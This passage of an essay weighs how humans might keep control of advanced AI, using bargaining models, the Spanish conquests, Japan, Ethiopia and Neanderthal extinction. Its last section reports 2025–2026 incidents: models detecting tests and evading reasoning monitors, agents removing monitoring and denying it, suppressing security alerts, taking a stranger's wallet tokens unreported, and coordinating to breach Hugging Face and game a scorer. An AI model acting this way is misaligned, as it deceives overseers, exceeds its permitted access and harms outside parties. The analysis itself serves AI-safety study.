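A decisive attack is different, because the victim can't punish it afterwards. Suppose a successful attacker would get 5 every month without sharing, worth 50 in total, and a failed attacker would get nothing. Attacking is then better than trading if the chance of success is above 60%. More profitable trade would raise this threshold, to 90% if trade were worth 4.5 a month to the AI. Salib and Goldstein's proposal could therefore make a large difference while AI gains a lot from dealing with people and isn't confident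 of winning. It would make much less difference once AI could do everything that people do for it.

Enforcement is also difficult. Human courts can make a company honour a contract because the state is stronger than the company. They could not do this to an AI system that had become stronger than the state, and that prospect is why the incumbent wants to fight early. Property rights might even hasten this outcome by allowing AI systems to accumulate money and computing power. The AI side would have doubts too, because a legislature that grants rights can repeal them. The AI side would trust the rights more if repealing them also damaged human businesses, as repeal would after years of trade.

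The models differ in what they assume about the two sides:

| Model | Power | Repetition | Enforceable promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press and Dyson's extortion | Equal, and neither side can remove the other | Many rounds | None, but a player can fix its strategy |
| Hilbe and colleagues' game with replacement | One side can replace the other | Many rounds | None |
| Fearon's bargaining range | Possibly unequal, but stable | One settlement | Not needed while power and costs stay the same |
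| The commitment problem | Moving towards the challenger | The stronger side can reopen the deal | None |
| Salib and Goldstein under today's law | Each side can permanently disable the other | One decisive choice | None |
| Salib and Goldstein with AI rights | Neither side is sure enough of victory to attack | Many small deals | Courts enforce contracts |

The column on power matters most for extinction, since repeated dealings can't restrain a side that could eliminate the other at little risk. Enforceable promises could prevent a war between humans and AI, but they would preserve human control only if people got good terms while they were still strong enough to insist on them.

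## Checking the model against human societies that met stronger rivals

Human contests are the main past cases where both sides could plan. If the bargaining model is right, an incumbent should do badly when it misjudges the challenger, when nobody can hold the challenger to a deal, and when the challenger's power is growing faster than its own. The Aztec and Inca states lost control to small Spanish forces in the sixteenth century. Japan and Ethiopia kept their independence when industrial powers threatened them in the nineteenth. The four cases fit the model fairly well, though they are too few to test it properly.

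### Two empires that fell

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 post for AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, summarises what followed. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000 people. The emperor Moctezuma received the Spaniards warily, and Cortés took him hostage and ruled the city through him. In 1520 the inhabitants rebelled, and the Spaniards fought their way out with heavy losses. They took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city that already resented the Aztecs. Smallpox then spread through the country. In 1521 Cortés attacked again with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and won. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with those allies.

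Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. An epidemic had struck the empire, and Atahualpa had just defeated his brother in a civil war for the throne. Atahualpa let Pizarro approach because Pizarro said he came in peace. At the meeting, Pizarro's men killed Atahualpa's attendants and captured him. Atahualpa then paid an enormous ransom in gold and silver, but the Spaniards kept the treasure and executed him. This is a very pure case of the commitment problem, because nobody could make Pizarro keep his side of the bargain. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet, later rebelled and wiped out four columns of reinforcements, but he could not retake the capital.

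Both emperors could plan, and both governed empires that their predecessors had built by conquest and diplomacy. According to Spanish chroniclers, Atahualpa had intended to capture the Spaniards himself. If so, his mistake was to assume that 168 men would not dare attack a ruler with tens of thousands of soldiers nearby. But the evidence about what the losers foresaw comes largely from the winners. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers recast the conquest as a just war and portrayed the local people as childlike. Stories of foolish native rulers therefore deserve some suspicion.

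### Two states that kept control

Japan had much longer to prepare. Its government, the shogunate, had restricted foreign contact for two centuries but still received news through Dutch and Chinese traders. It learned that Britain had defeated China in 1842, and the Dutch warned it in 1852 that an American fleet was coming. Commodore Matthew Perry arrived the next year with four warships, two of them steamers, and Japan had nothing that could match them. The shogunate gave way, and by the end of the 1850s it had signed treaties that limited Japan's control over its tariffs and exempted foreigners from Japanese courts.

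The strongest resistance came from Satsuma and Chōshū, two regional domains. After Western ships bombarded both in 1863 and 1864, their leaders concluded that they could not expel the foreigners by force and bought Western weapons instead. They led the overthrow of the shogunate in 1868. The new Meiji government sent officials abroad to study foreign institutions, hired foreign experts and built a conscript army. Foreigners lost their exemption from Japanese courts in 1899, and Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911.

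Unlike the incumbent in the commitment problem, Japan gained power relative to its rivals after it settled, so it could renegotiate the deal. But the shogunate had fallen by then. A country can keep its independence while its rulers lose power, so whether "the incumbent" was displaced depends on whether we mean the country or its rulers.

In 1868 a British expedition defeated the Ethiopian emperor Tewodros and then left, so Ethiopia had seen what a European army could do. Italy occupied the port of Massawa in 1885 and began to expand inland. In 1889 the future emperor Menelik II signed a treaty with Italy. The Italian text obliged him to conduct his foreign affairs through Italy, while the Amharic text only allowed him to. Menelik rejected the Italian reading and later the whole treaty. Meanwhile he acquired modern rifles from several countries, including Italy.

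When Italy and Ethiopia went to war, most of Ethiopia's regional rulers joined Emperor Menelik II, although some had been his rivals. At Adwa in March 1896, roughly 100,000 Ethiopians, most of them with firearms, destroyed an Italian force of under 20,000. The Italian government had pressed its general for a victory and badly underestimated its opponent. This looks like Fearon's first route to war, in which one side doesn't know how strong the other is. Italy then recognised Ethiopia's independence, although it kept Eritrea, and in 1935 it invaded again with aircraft and poison gas. Ethiopia counts as an incumbent that kept control only if we end the comparison before that second invasion.

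| | Aztec state | Inca state | Japan | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | About two years from the first Spanish ships off the coast to the emperor's capture | About four years from Pizarro's first visit to the emperor's capture | 11 years from China's defeat to Perry's arrival, then 15 to the Meiji government | 11 years from the Italian landing at Massawa to Adwa |
| Gap in arms | Large: no steel, horses or guns | Large, for the same reasons | Large at sea in 1853 | Small by 1896 |
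| Access to the rival's technology | Almost none beyond captured items | Almost none beyond captured items | Could buy it and learn to make it | Could buy it, but made little |
| Internal unity | Weak: many subject and rival cities joined Cortés | Weak: a civil war had just ended | Mixed: a short civil war, then a strong central government | Fairly strong in 1896 |
| What the incumbent foresaw | Danger, but apparently not the seizure of its ruler | Apparently expected to capture the Spaniards | That resistance in the 1850s would fail | That Italy meant to control it |
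| What the challenger foresaw | That it could use local resentment | That capturing the emperor would paralyse his army | That a show of force would open the ports | An easy victory |

The states that survived differ from the others most clearly in warning time and in access to the rival's technology. The two probably worked together, since a long warning helps only if a state can use the time to prepare. Menelik spent the years before Adwa importing rifles, whereas the Aztecs had nobody to buy steel from. Unity is a less consistent explanation, because Japan survived despite fighting a civil war while responding to its rivals.

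### Cortés as a precedent for AI

Kokotajlo uses the Spanish conquests and a Portuguese one to argue against a simple model in which a group can take over the world only if it starts with more power than everyone else combined, or grows much faster than everyone else for a while. His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who set out in 1506 to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. Afonso usually had only about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannon, and neither plague nor civil war helped him, but by 1513 he had largely succeeded.

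Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if its technology and strategy are only somewhat better, it knows little about the region, and its members are fighting among themselves. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish army that had come to arrest him. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Spanish equipment and training could have conquered Mexico, so he thinks the conquest also depended on skill in strategy and diplomacy. The Spaniards and Portuguese had acquired that skill through earlier conquests, while their opponents had never faced such an invasion. He infers that an AI system might take over without godlike technology. It might, for example, advise one group of people in a conflict with another and end up as the real ruler of both.

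The most serious objection, which Matthew Barnett raised in reply to the post, is that Old World diseases were the main reason the Aztecs and Incas fell. On his account, smallpox started the Inca civil war by killing the emperor, his successor and most other leaders, and it also wrecked the Aztec chain of command. He added that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had weapons no better than those of the Aztecs and Incas. Africans already had immunity to the diseases that devastated the Americas.

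Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success. He also argued that losing even 90% of its people would not reduce a society's strength by much more than 90%. If 900,000 of 1 million people died, the survivors would still outnumber 500 invaders by 200 to 1. Barnett answered that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people can no longer organise the rest. Kokotajlo at first accepted a caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew it after reading three histories, and says in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion has not changed.

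The order of events in Mexico gives each side some support. Cortés captured Moctezuma before smallpox reached Tenochtitlan, so disease can't explain his boldest success. But the inhabitants then drove him out, and he took the city only after the epidemic. By then he had also gathered many more allies, so the two causes are hard to separate. Ethiopia's history suggests that disaster alone does not decide whether a society can resist a stronger rival. A cattle plague and famine killed perhaps a third of Ethiopians between 1888 and 1892, yet Ethiopia defeated Italy at Adwa four years later.

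Local allies create a different problem for the precedent. Spaniards made up only about 1% of the army that took Tenochtitlan. The war was largely between peoples of the region, so the claim that 500 men conquered an empire of millions leaves out most of the fighting. Kokotajlo acknowledges the allies and treats winning them over as part of the Spaniards' skill. That seems reasonable, but the skill could work only because many cities already wanted the Aztecs gone. The allies correctly predicted that Cortés would help them defeat the Aztecs, but they didn't foresee what would happen once he no longer needed them. A country that defeated another with an AI system's help would be in much the same position.

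The choice of cases is the weakest part of Kokotajlo's argument. He defends it by arguing that three conquerors from one small part of Europe overthrew or outfought much larger powers within a few decades, and that this is unlikely to be luck. He hadn't heard of Afonso when he began the post, but he predicted that a third case would exist and then found him. He also says that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success.

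But some expeditions failed. Even Afonso could not capture Aden, which he needed to close the Red Sea. Pánfilo de Narváez, the man who had tried to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, only four of whom are known to have reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto had been with Pizarro in Peru, so he had the experience that Kokotajlo considers decisive. He took about 600 men into the same region in 1539, found no empire to seize, and died there three years later. His failure suggests that centralised empires were easier to take over, because whoever held the emperor could give orders to everyone else.

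Mexico and Peru also provide less evidence than two independent successes would, because Pizarro probably copied Cortés, as Kokotajlo himself suggests. The Spanish could fail and try again. If Cortés had died in 1520, Spain would have lost a few hundred men and somebody else could have tried, whereas the Aztecs had to win every time. This advantage did not depend on cunning, and it would apply to AI if people can survive many failed takeover attempts but could not reverse a successful one.

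Kokotajlo's argument is therefore more useful for refuting the simple model than for estimating a probability. One clear case is enough to show that a challenger can win without starting with more power than everybody else combined, but not to show how often a weaker challenger wins.

### The disputed case of the Neanderthals

The replacement of the Neanderthals is the only one of these contests that ended in extinction, so it would be the most useful case if we understood it. Modern humans reached Europe about 45,000 years ago, according to Stanford News (2016), and the Neanderthals there disappeared within about 5,000 years. Researchers disagree about whether modern humans needed any advantage to replace them.

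*An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) attributes the replacement of Neanderthals to a difference in culture, meaning things like the number and quality of a group's tools. *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* (Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues, 2018) explains that in the model, larger populations are more likely to produce innovations, and innovations allow a region to support more people. One species can therefore end up with a large, skilled population while another with the same learning ability ends up with a small, less skilled one.

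Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region can support 100 people with simple tools or 300 with better ones, and that each modern human uses up half as much of what Neanderthals need as another Neanderthal would. If both species have simple tools, they settle at about 67 each. If the modern humans have better tools, they can grow to 300. They then use as much of what Neanderthals need as 150 Neanderthals would, which is more than the 100 the region can support, so the Neanderthals die out. This can happen even if only a few modern humans arrive, provided they keep their skills until their numbers grow. But if each modern human uses only a fifth as much of what Neanderthals need as another Neanderthal would, about 42 Neanderthals survive.

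Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, get the same outcome without giving either group an advantage. In their model, Europe has room for a fixed number of bands. At each step one band dies out at random and a copy of another takes its place, usually one already in Europe but sometimes one that has just arrived from Africa. As long as migration runs only from Africa to Europe, the Neanderthals are certain to disappear eventually, because only modern humans can be replenished from outside.

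Repeated migration can make replacement likely even when no band has an advantage. If Europe holds 100 equally matched bands, the descendants of one newly settled band have a 1% chance of eventually filling the continent. If 300 bands settle and each is treated as a separate attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Kolodny and Feldman also let Neanderthals migrate to Africa. When Africa held ten times as many bands and equal numbers migrated each way, the Neanderthals still won only about 10% of the time.

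Kolodny and Feldman tested whether chance could have replaced the Neanderthals quickly enough. Assuming that Europe supported 5,000 people in bands of 50 and that the two species overlapped for 12,000 years, they would reject their model only if a band's territory changed hands less than about once in 500 years. But failing to reject a model is weak evidence that it is true. They say that the two species probably did differ in ways that affected survival, and offer chance as a baseline that other explanations must improve on. Replacement in the model also results mostly from the larger African population and the one-way migration, and either could have resulted from some earlier advantage.

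Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient*, simulated small populations without competitors for 10,000 years, using the birth and death rates of modern hunter-gatherers. An Allee effect is a fall in growth when a population becomes sparse, for instance because people struggle to find mates. All ten simulated populations of 1,000 people died out if this effect reduced the share of women giving birth each year from 33% to 25%, or from one birth every three years to one every four. A four-year interval is normal for some living hunter-gatherers. Inbreeding alone was unlikely to cause extinction.

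Later evidence supports them on inbreeding. Day (2026), in *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*, reports that DNA from 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France between 49,000 and 40,000 years ago showed almost no sign of mating between close relatives. But this also makes it harder to believe that every late Neanderthal group was tiny and isolated.

A November 2026 study by Marco Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues gives modern humans a larger role. They simulated Neanderthals and modern humans in Europe under a changing climate. According to Discover Magazine's *Climate Change Alone Can't Fully Explain Neanderthal Extinction*, climate change alone wiped out the Neanderthals in less than 2% of the simulations. The risk of extinction rose sharply when modern humans spread in large numbers, because they kept Neanderthals from returning to areas they had abandoned and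 cut their groups off from each other. Infobae's *Cómo el Homo sapiens habría sellado el destino de los neandertales* (2026) adds that modern humans needed neither better technology nor fighting to have this effect.

This result conflicts with the claim that Neanderthals would probably have died out anyway, but it fits another suggestion by Vaesen and colleagues, that modern humans did harm simply by settling between Neanderthal groups. *Not by demography alone*, a philosophical critique of such models, rejects the sharp division between population size and competition, arguing that population factors act both through competition and the environment and together with them. This seems right, since a group that occupies the land between two others is competing for that land even without fighting. The models therefore differ more in their terminology than in their accounts of what happened.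 They still don't show how large any competitive advantage was, and it could have been zero.

### Planning without a plan to replace anyone

Even if both species planned well, probably nobody planned the replacement. People could plan a hunt, or a move to a better valley, without knowing that their descendants would be the only humans left in Europe. Wakano and colleagues cite estimates that modern humans advanced by 0.4 to 0.5 kilometres a year. That is 10 to 12 kilometres in a generation of 25 years, so a person might have seen the frontier move less than a day's walk in that time. Neanderthals could likewise respond to a rival band in the next valley, but not to a process that took 200 generations and nobody could observe.

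The contest was therefore less like a dispute between two states than the abilities of the two species suggest. Foresight affects displacement only if somebody can foresee it, or at least some step towards it. Otherwise, one planning species can displace another as blindly as one weed displaces another. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that people could lose their influence through many ordinary decisions. The large difference is speed, because people living through a change that takes 20 years would see it happening, although they might still disagree about its cause.

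### How much weight the cases can bear

Two of the four states lost control, but this doesn't justify a base rate of 50%, because the cases were chosen with their outcomes already known. A more systematic choice of cases suggests a higher rate. By 1914, European powers controlled all of Africa except Ethiopia and Liberia, even though African rulers could plan, and many negotiated, bought guns and formed alliances. But the African cases are not a large independent sample either, because the same few empires conquered most of the continent within about 30 years, with similar weapons and medicines.

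The cases support some limited conclusions. An incumbent that can plan can still lose control, even to a challenger with far fewer people and no greater intelligence. Planning seems to help most when the incumbent has years of warning and can obtain whatever makes the challenger strong. In Mexico and Peru, the peoples who lost control did not die out. The Aztec and Inca states disappeared and their peoples suffered terrible losses, but millions of people still speak Nahuatl and Quechua, the main languages of the two empires.

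It is harder to say how far these conclusions extend to AI, because in every case both sides had similar minds. Japanese students could learn shipbuilding from British engineers in a few years, and Menelik could understand what the Italian government wanted. People may not be able to learn what a much more capable AI system knows, or guess its goals, as easily. The conquerors also wanted their subjects' labour and taxes, which gave those subjects some protection. People would lose that protection once AI could manage without them.

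In some respects humanity is better placed than any of the four states. People have had years of warning, they build the challenger themselves, and they can study it before they use it. They can also use AI systems to defend themselves against other AI systems, much as Menelik used Italian rifles against Italy. But AI systems, unlike rifles, might have goals of their own and take the other side.

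## Checking it against what AI systems and their developers did in 2025 and 2026

The earlier steps relied on assumptions about how well AI systems plan against people and how quickly people respond. Tests and incidents from 2025 and 2026 provide direct evidence on both. AI systems deceived people and automated checks, and they can often tell a test from real use, but no known case involved a plan to displace humans. People usually acted within days of understanding an incident, though they sometimes took three months to notice one.

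### Can AI systems tell when people are testing them?

An AI system that meant to turn on people later would have to behave well during their tests, so it would gain from knowing when it was being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a study in which they trained OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that a user needed. Covert actions became much rarer, but the trained models also recognised tests more often. Further experiments suggested that recognising a test made a model behave better, so some of the improvement may have come from that recognition rather than from greater honesty.

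*EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures how well newer models recognise tests. Twelve models read transcripts from tests and from real use, and estimated the probability that each transcript came from a test. A model's score is the chance that it gives a random test transcript a higher probability than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and the leading commercial models also scored well above chance. The models sometimes disagreed. On GDPval, a set of realistic professional tasks, GPT-5.4 more often relied on how realistic the task was, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview more often relied on explicit signs of a test.

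An invented example shows how much this ability could help a system misbehave unobserved. Suppose 1 in 100 of its tasks is a test, and it recognises 80% of tests but mistakes 20% of real tasks for tests. If it misbehaves only when a task looks real, the chance that the task is a test falls from 1% to 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.792), or about 0.25%. Over 400 acts of misbehaviour, it would still have about a 64% chance of misbehaving during at least one test, compared with 98% if it couldn't recognise tests at all. But if it needed to misbehave only once, the chance of doing so during a test would be only about 1 in 400.

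Models rarely mention suspecting a test unless somebody asks. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) examined the written reasoning of 15 models that had received hints about which answer someone preferred. Eleven of them treated the exchange as a test less than 5% of the time in every condition. The average was 2.7% when the hint came from the user and 0.9% when it came through a tool. *SayDo* (2026) found more suspicion among models controlling simulated robots. In hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, models suspected a test in 19% of episodes that needed a single reply and 6% of those in which they had to keep controlling the robot. Most of the episodes in which a model suspected a test came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

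These low rates don't contradict the high scores in *EvalDetectBench*. A model may be able to recognise a test but not consider whether it is in one, which is harmless. It may also recognise the test without writing that down, which would make its written reasoning a poor guide to what it has detected.

Suspicion can also change what a model does. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference, and the model suspected a test in a fifth of episodes, the tests would show an unsafe rate of 0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 39% = 36%, close to the 39% expected when it suspects nothing. If it always suspected a test, the measured rate would be 24%, which understates the 39% rate by more than a third. But suspicion doesn't always lead to caution. One model considered refusing a hazardous pour, decided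 that the test probably required it, and went ahead.

The newest evidence comes from the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, which OpenAI published in November 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both it and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. On most other alignment tests, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but an unchanged score is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model recognises more tests.

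Mowshowitz expects that monitoring a model's reasoning will soon have little value in the cases that matter most, although he accepts that monitors who see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. He may be too pessimistic, because a model that can evade monitors in a test doesn't necessarily evade them in use. But training can easily teach a model to evade them. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour that appeared in their reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. No model had to plan this, since training would favour any reasoning that avoided the penalty.

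### Deception during ordinary work

AI systems have also misled people outside tests. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, i suoi agenti AI disattivano i controlli* (2026) describes two incidents during programming work inside OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra removed monitoring from a user's code, because a reference version had none, and then denied it when asked. GPT-6.1 Sol blocked automatic alerts to the company's security team, citing an old instruction not to send messages through the same service. OpenAI does not yet know whether such behaviour is accidental or systematic, and is developing tests to find out.

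In a third case, an OpenAI research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app on a test network. According to Kiến Thức's *AI OpenAI tự biện minh rồi lấy tiền từ ví crypto lạ*, the model used tokens from a stranger's wallet without permission. It first considered whether this was ethical, then went ahead because the tokens had no real value. Its final report did not mention the wallet.

Astra's denial and the other model's silence about the wallet could each be strategic deception or a habit that training had reinforced. The most natural reading is that each system was trying to finish a job and treated its own judgement as permission, which would be worrying but not hostile. However, a system preparing to escape control would also remove a monitor, so the act alone can't settle the question. It would be more informative to vary what the user knows, the test suggested earlier for telling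 prediction from habit.

OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September (Fried and Sabin 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). They included hidden errors, misused credentials and files that agents moved online, and all involved unreleased models during training or evaluation (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). These reports show that such behaviour happens, but we can't use them to estimate how often, because OpenAI's agents carry out an enormous number of tasks and the reports cover only those in which something went wrong.

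### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The test used tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately, and some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

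About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents were copies of the research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are like this. The agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and for information about how the automated scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent.

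| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or records seemed to be the main motive for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

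One agent divided the work on fooling the scorer among hundreds of others, and agents about to run out of time passed their notes to newcomers. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results might help the rest. One agent reasoned that its own run was already nearly worthless, so sacrificing it was rational. This cooperation arose within hours and lasted for days, whereas Adami and Hintze had expected cooperation among players that recognise their own kind to be a short-lived advantage.

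In all this, the agents were reasoning strategically about how to pass a test, not planning to displace humans. Nearly all the deception they discussed was aimed at automated checks, and they rarely reasoned about hiding from people. Agents that sacrifice their own runs for a better score elsewhere also don't seem to value survival for its own sake. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied.

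The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face partly to get around this check. OpenAI used no such scorer. The agents had worked out the answers within hours of setting up the message board, and could have passed by submitting them. This supports the earlier point that a plan is limited by the accuracy of the planner's model of its opponent. That limit is hardly reassuring, though, since Hugging Face was still attacked.

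Other findings are more worrying. Two-thirds of the sampled agents aimed to get infrastructure or credentials that would be useful for many purposes, as the argument from instrumental convergence predicts even for a goal as small as passing a test. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one.

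Training probably explains much of the agents' behaviour. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, OpenAI says it had trained the research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents. During part of that training, agents were already using an earlier message board, which OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI therefore trained for two useful traits and got a harmful combination, much as a breeder selecting for one trait can miss a by-product.

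The evidence on motives has some weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part, to analyse it. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was analysing, and that they can't rule out that it lied. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although every case the investigators found was an obvious small-scale test. But the agents wrote openly about cheating and showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. If they had been hiding a plan against humanity, they would probably have been more careful about what else they wrote.

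A larger gap is that the investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Their willingness to attack a company for a test score does not settle this. The Decoder (2026) reports that METR had earlier listed this among the questions that investigators of such incidents should answer, along with whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour.

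### How long people took to notice

Successful eradication campaigns depend on finding the invader early, and the same is likely true of AI systems that escape control. The table below gives the delays in the main incidents of 2026. The dates for Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems come mostly from OpenAI, and those for the wallet come from Kiến Thức. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure, and Press Trust of India reported the September training incident.

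| Incident | When it happened | When someone noticed | When the developer disclosed it | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during evaluations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July, three to four months after the first breach | Paused some evaluations and training for several weeks |
| OpenAI agents get internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | By 26 May | Around 26 May | August | Continued testing |
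| OpenAI agents access the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | Told the government on 10 September, after 84 days | Notified the government |
| OpenAI agents take over an internal OpenAI system | 26 June | First alert on 27 June, takeover found on 5 July | August | Let the test continue on 27 June, took the system offline on 5 July, resumed testing on 7 July |
| OpenAI model uses a stranger's wallet | 26 June | 25 September, after 91 days | After 25 September | Added safeguards on internet access |
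| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face by 13 July; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | 21 July, 10 days after it began | Stopped the test on 20 July and shut down the research model's family by 29 July |
| OpenAI agent in training contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September, within five days | Stopped the run and paused other training |

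The agents moved much faster than the people responsible for them. They gained administrative access to several of Hugging Face's systems less than 13 hours after first running code on one of its machines. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the breach to connect it with its own agents.

Hugging Face did better. It caught and contained the attack, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026). It was also lucky. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because some unrelated process ended their runs. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

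OpenAI was slow to act despite repeated warnings. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach, an internal team saw agents using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the same test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents caused an outage. OpenAI fixed the faults it found and restarted the tests within two days, while the managers handling incident response still did not understand why the message board mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice and to act. The failure to act seems to have mattered more, since somebody at OpenAI had noticed each time.

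OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack. That makes the delay less typical of AI in ordinary use. But these agents were also relatively easy to detect, because their activity was conspicuous and they rarely tried to hide from people. If tracing them took nine days, a less conspicuous system that was trying to hide could have stayed undetected for much longer.

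The less noticeable incidents support this. OpenAI took 91 days to notice the use of the wallet, and found it only because it had extended its monitoring to old records. A table drawn up in August would have left the case out. A table drawn up today must also leave out any incident that nobody has found yet, so the known delays are probably shorter than the average for all incidents.

The number of known incidents is also a minimum. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested the allegation, and what counts as a loss of control here may be minor. But if the figure is roughly right, most of these incidents have never become public.

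Outside investigators could estimate how many incidents people have missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's monitors find 40 incidents in a set of records, and that a second team searching separately finds 30, of which 15 are already on OpenAI's list. Because the monitors caught half of the incidents the second team found, they seem to catch about half of all incidents. The true total would then be about 80, including about 25 that neither team found. If the two teams use similar methods, they will tend to miss the same incidents, and the true total will be higher than this estimate.

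### Pauses, promises and competition

Developers apologised after these incidents and also halted some of their work. OpenAI stopped all work with the research model on 25 July. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in training aimed at new products, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. By 25 September it had paused most other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. Press Trust of India attributed this pause to the incident of 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. A few days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not good enough at staying within its authority or telling users what it had done.

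In September Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. On 29 September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors but is not legally enforceable. OpenAI has since reached agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026). Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would catch them.

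On a hopeful reading, this is what an incumbent that plans should do. People detected the danger, stopped, and changed their rules before anyone had suffered irreversible harm. They gave up valuable work, since a shelved model earns nothing. They also learned from one incident to the next, whereas native birds can't study a near miss and prepare for the next snake. OpenAI found the wallet case through its wider monitoring, and it responded faster in September than in June.

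The pessimistic reading starts from the same events. Detection was late, the companies decided for themselves when to stop and restart, and competition continued. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after lifting the hold on its largest training run. On 17 November, after resuming training with internet access cut off, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which recognises more tests and evades some monitors better than its predecessor. Bloomberg notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI advertised its model as better than Anthropic's best at some professional work and much cheaper.

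The outside checks have limits too. According to Inc. Russia (2026), Apollo may examine only the models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons. An evaluator working on those terms can still find a great deal, as happened in the August investigation, but would struggle to find a problem in a model that OpenAI had not thought to include.

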